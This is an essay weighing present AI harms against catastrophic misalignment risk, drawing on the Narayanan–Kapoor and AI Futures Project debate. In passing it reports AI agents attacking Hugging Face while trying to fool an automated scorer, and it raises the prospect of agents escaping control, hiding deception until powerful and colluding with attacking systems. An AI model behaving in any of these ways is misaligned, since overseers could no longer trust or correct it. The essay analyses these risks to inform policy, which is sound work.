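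A harm may have no link to the catastrophe people fear because the two have different causes. The target database still listed the Minab school as part of a naval base, but that error isn't evidence about whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown. In the calculation above, the strike was about equally likely whether or not misaligned AI will cause extinction, so it should not change an estimate of that risk.

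This is right about the mechanism but leaves out how organisations respond to danger. A company that ignores a security alert during a test may also ignore one when the stakes are higher, and an army that skips checks to save time may do the same with more autonomous systems. Documented harms can therefore be evidence about the last premise of the extinction argument, that people would not recover in time, even when they are not evidence about what an AI would want.

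### The case for putting catastrophe first

The usual argument for putting catastrophe first starts from its size. Suppose one project would certainly prevent 1,000 deaths and another, at the same cost, would slightly reduce the chance that all 8 billion people die. The two prevent the same expected number of deaths if the reduction is

1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125,

or 1.25 in 10 million. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would need the second project to remove only one part in 80,000 of that risk. At a chance of 0.1%, it would need to remove one part in 8,000. Few projects of any kind save 1,000 people for certain, and if the first had only a 50% chance of success, the break-even point would be half as high.

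This version counts only people now alive, so it avoids Loi and colleagues' objection about people not yet born. It also leaves out irreversibility. Including it would strengthen the case, because nobody could study an extinction and try again.

The obvious objection is that nobody can measure a change of 1.25 in 10 million. An observer would have to compare 8 million Earths with the project and 8 million without it to expect to see one fewer extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk of extinction from AI, as an insurer would, and no exact rules like those of poker.

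The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the same is largely true of nuclear war. The group, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, points to forecasts of a nuclear war before 2050 on the prediction site Metaculus. The middle half of those forecasts ranged from 16% to 40%. Two teams of skilled forecasters also differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in such a war. Few people conclude from this disagreement that governments should ignore nuclear weapons.

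A funder can also calculate a tiny probability from larger ones that are easier to discuss. For example, a project might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a safety measure adopted that would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%. The project would then reduce the risk by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 expected lives. But both inputs are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from 80 lives to 800,000. That range includes the rival project's 1,000 lives.

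It is even harder to know whether a project would help or do harm. A safety team's technique might make models more useful and so speed up the race to build them. If a project could either raise or lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, its chance of helping would have to exceed its chance of harming by 1 in 8,000 to match the 1,000 lives. That margin is small, but anyone unsure which effect is more likely can't claim it.

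The reply therefore shows that people should not ignore a danger merely because they cannot measure it, but not that any particular project to prevent extinction is a better use of money than saving 1,000 people. To show that, the project's supporters need to explain which step towards catastrophe it would block and why it would not make another step easier.

### The case for putting present harms first

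People who work on present harms can name the victims and often find out whether a remedy worked. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor describe software from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals could discover this by comparing its warnings with patients' outcomes, but researchers trying to align a superintelligence have no such outcomes to check their work against.

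Someone can also usually be held accountable for present harms. A court can order a company to pay compensation, and a regulator can require changes. But accountability produces useful feedback only if somebody can make the responsible party disclose what happened. In the Minab case, the responsible government is known but has not published its investigation.

Some people would put present victims first even if work on catastrophe were expected to prevent more deaths. Bristow and colleagues associate alignment research with the utilitarian aim of protecting the interests of as many people as possible, and AI ethics research with giving priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. A family that a tax office has wrongly accused of fraud has a claim against the state, and saving more lives elsewhere doesn't cancel that claim. The break-even calculation is also based on deaths, so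 it leaves out most of the harm from fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes.

The main objection is that waiting for evidence fails if the first clear case kills everyone. The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some commentators extrapolated from the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan and others thought predicting a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. Governments that waited for proof lost time they could have used to prepare. The group thinks it is a mistake to be very uncertain about a danger and then act as if it were certain to be harmless.

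COVID-19 is a helpful example for this argument because the warnings came true. The group considers whether it should also count false alarms, such as the fear of Halley's Comet in 1910, and answers that it only asks for decisions based on the best available judgment. That is reasonable, but it gives less guidance than the pandemic example suggests. There had been pandemics before, and by March 2020 doctors could observe the new virus spreading and killing people, whereas nobody can observe a superintelligence yet.

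Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to come first. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Organisations normally require a system to prove itself in less important work before they trust it with more. This catches faults that show up early but works less well for a system that behaves until it has enough power, although Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can detect such deception by inspecting the model's internal workings.

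The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed their faults early, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation. But OpenAI had missed or dismissed several earlier warnings, so a visible failure doesn't guarantee a correction. Cotra also fears that future agents could hide their actions better, since the July agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Current evidence justifies acting before a catastrophe, but mainly on faults that people have already seen.

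### Remedies that serve both

The choice is less severe than these arguments suggest, because some remedies help with both kinds of danger.

| Remedy | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals recurring frauds and break-ins | Reveals whether agents are escaping control more often |
| Outside testing and investigation | Finds bias, security flaws and false claims | Finds deception and dangerous abilities |
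| Hardened infrastructure | Protects hospitals and companies from criminals | Makes a grid harder to disable, whoever attacks it |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes harm a company has hidden | Exposes dangers a company has hidden |
| Current lists of schools and hospitals for military planners | Prevents some mistaken strikes | Little |
| Compensation for people wrongly accused by an algorithm | Repairs some of the damage | Little |
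| Methods for aligning an AI far more capable than people | Little, unless they also work on today's models | Central |
| An international limit on training the most powerful models | Some, by slowing new abilities | Could prevent a dangerous system from being built |

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is the best evidence of agreement between people who disagree about most other things. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three *AI 2027* authors. All five wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They agreed that alignment was unsolved and should not be the only defence, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government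 decisions.

They shared a forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations has already proved this wrong. The policies do not depend on the forecast, and faster progress makes them more urgent.

Each of these remedies can still fail in its details. European regulators may share the incident reports they receive with American counterparts, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in developers' duty to report. It argues that regulators must interpret the law according to its purpose, or incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported. A reporting rule that covers only completed harm would miss some of the events we could learn most from about catastrophe.

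Outside investigation also needs enough time and access. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the testing group METR proposes investigating whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues lasted only six days and did not examine training.

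### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot predict. They favour policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. These include early warning systems, technical expertise in government, support for a free press and help for defenders who want to use AI.

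"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in a narrower sense than usual. It defines a risk as speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along. For example, astronomers first gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth, then ruled out a collision. Nuclear war is not speculative by this definition, even though it has no recent precedent. The AI Futures Project objects that the definition would also make many softer harms speculative, such as AI's effect on social trust, because nobody yet knows whether AI will weaken trust or strengthen it.

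Resilience relies on defences outside the AI model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, but an email filter can block a suspicious message whoever wrote it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can likewise screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI. These defences would also hinder a misaligned agent that tried to trick an employee or order materials for a weapon.

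The alternative is to restrict who can build or use powerful models, which Narayanan and Kapoor call *nonproliferation*. They think it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a model leaked. The two goals can conflict here, because releasing models openly might help defenders and prevent monopolies but would make a dangerous model impossible to recall. Kasirzadeh would use both approaches, with central oversight of the most advanced AI to guard against decisive risks and a network of sector regulators to track risks that accumulate.

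The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor exaggerate this conflict. It favours international treaties and rules for the largest companies, which could limit both misalignment and the concentration of power without banning open models. It also points out a gap in the case for resilience. Giving defenders more AI may not help if the defending systems are themselves misaligned, because they could cooperate with the attacking systems.

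Another gap, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, is that their analysis leaves out military AI, so their argument does not cover the drones in Ukraine or the strike on Minab. Stronger networks and better email filters would not have protected the school in Minab. To protect it, the government that chose the targets would have had to provide a correct database and enough time to check it.

Their argument is strongest for cyberattacks, which they wrote about again in May 2026. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies as poorly defended. They want experts to use AI to search these systems for weaknesses, and they want rewards for anyone who reports a flaw. They accept that restricting an advanced model can give defenders time to prepare. But they argue that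 models anyone can download are only months behind, so the delay helps little unless defenders use it to make repairs.

Governments still have reasons to choose restriction, because a president can restrict a company's model by order, while resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. The American government did this in June 2026 with models including Anthropic's Mythos. Lawfare attributes the decision to fear of cyberattacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models away from attackers may draw money and political attention away from repairing weak infrastructure. This worry is more specific than the distraction hypothesis, because restriction and resilience address the same danger.

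Kapoor and Narayanan also observed in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers. Expert agreement had removed one obstacle, but the measures still needed legislation and funding.

### Separating the size of a risk from its politics

Part of the dispute is about motives, and better forecasts would not settle that part. Sætra and Danaher recommend separating the question of how likely and harmful a risk is from the question of what people gain by talking about it. LeCun's charge that Anthropic wanted favourable regulation, for example, concerns the second question.

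They also recommend dividing effort in proportion to each risk. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which it can no longer emit so much carbon.

Recognising a risk does not commit anyone to spending money on it. An organisation can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else (for instance, through insurance) or stop the activity that causes it. A critic could accept that AI might cause extinction and still argue that governments should tolerate the risk for now, because the available projects are too unlikely to reduce it. Debating that would be more useful than debating whether the danger is a fantasy, since both sides could say what evidence would change their minds.

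The separation can't be complete. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some scholars consider measuring risk a political act, because somebody decides which harms to count. The cases give this view some support, since the Pentagon's decision to withhold its report on Minab affects how large AI's role appears, and OpenAI decided which records outside investigators could see. Interests are a good reason to demand those records, but they aren't a substitute for the evidence in them.

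### Dividing what remains

Even with shared remedies, some choices about how to divide effort remain, and the two sides disagree even about who has more resources now. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Loi and colleagues point to the $336 million that one funder, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research. Both figures could be right, since the number of papers and one funder's spending are different measures of resources.

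Neither figure shows where the next grant would do the most good. A field with little money may have good projects waiting, or few worth funding. The argument from size has the same weakness if it compares whole problems. Extinction would be worse than any fraud, but a funder chooses between particular projects, and an extra alignment researcher might achieve less than an engineer who secures a hospital network.

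The case for new funding is strongest for the shared remedies, because they are useful whichever side is right about extinction. These include hospital security and independent investigations, which are short of resources and already useful today. For other projects, funders should ask for evidence suited to the work. Researchers working on wrongful arrests can report whether the number of arrests fell. Because nobody can count extinctions prevented, misalignment researchers can instead predict how a new model will behave when it believes nobody is watching, and funders can check whether they were right.
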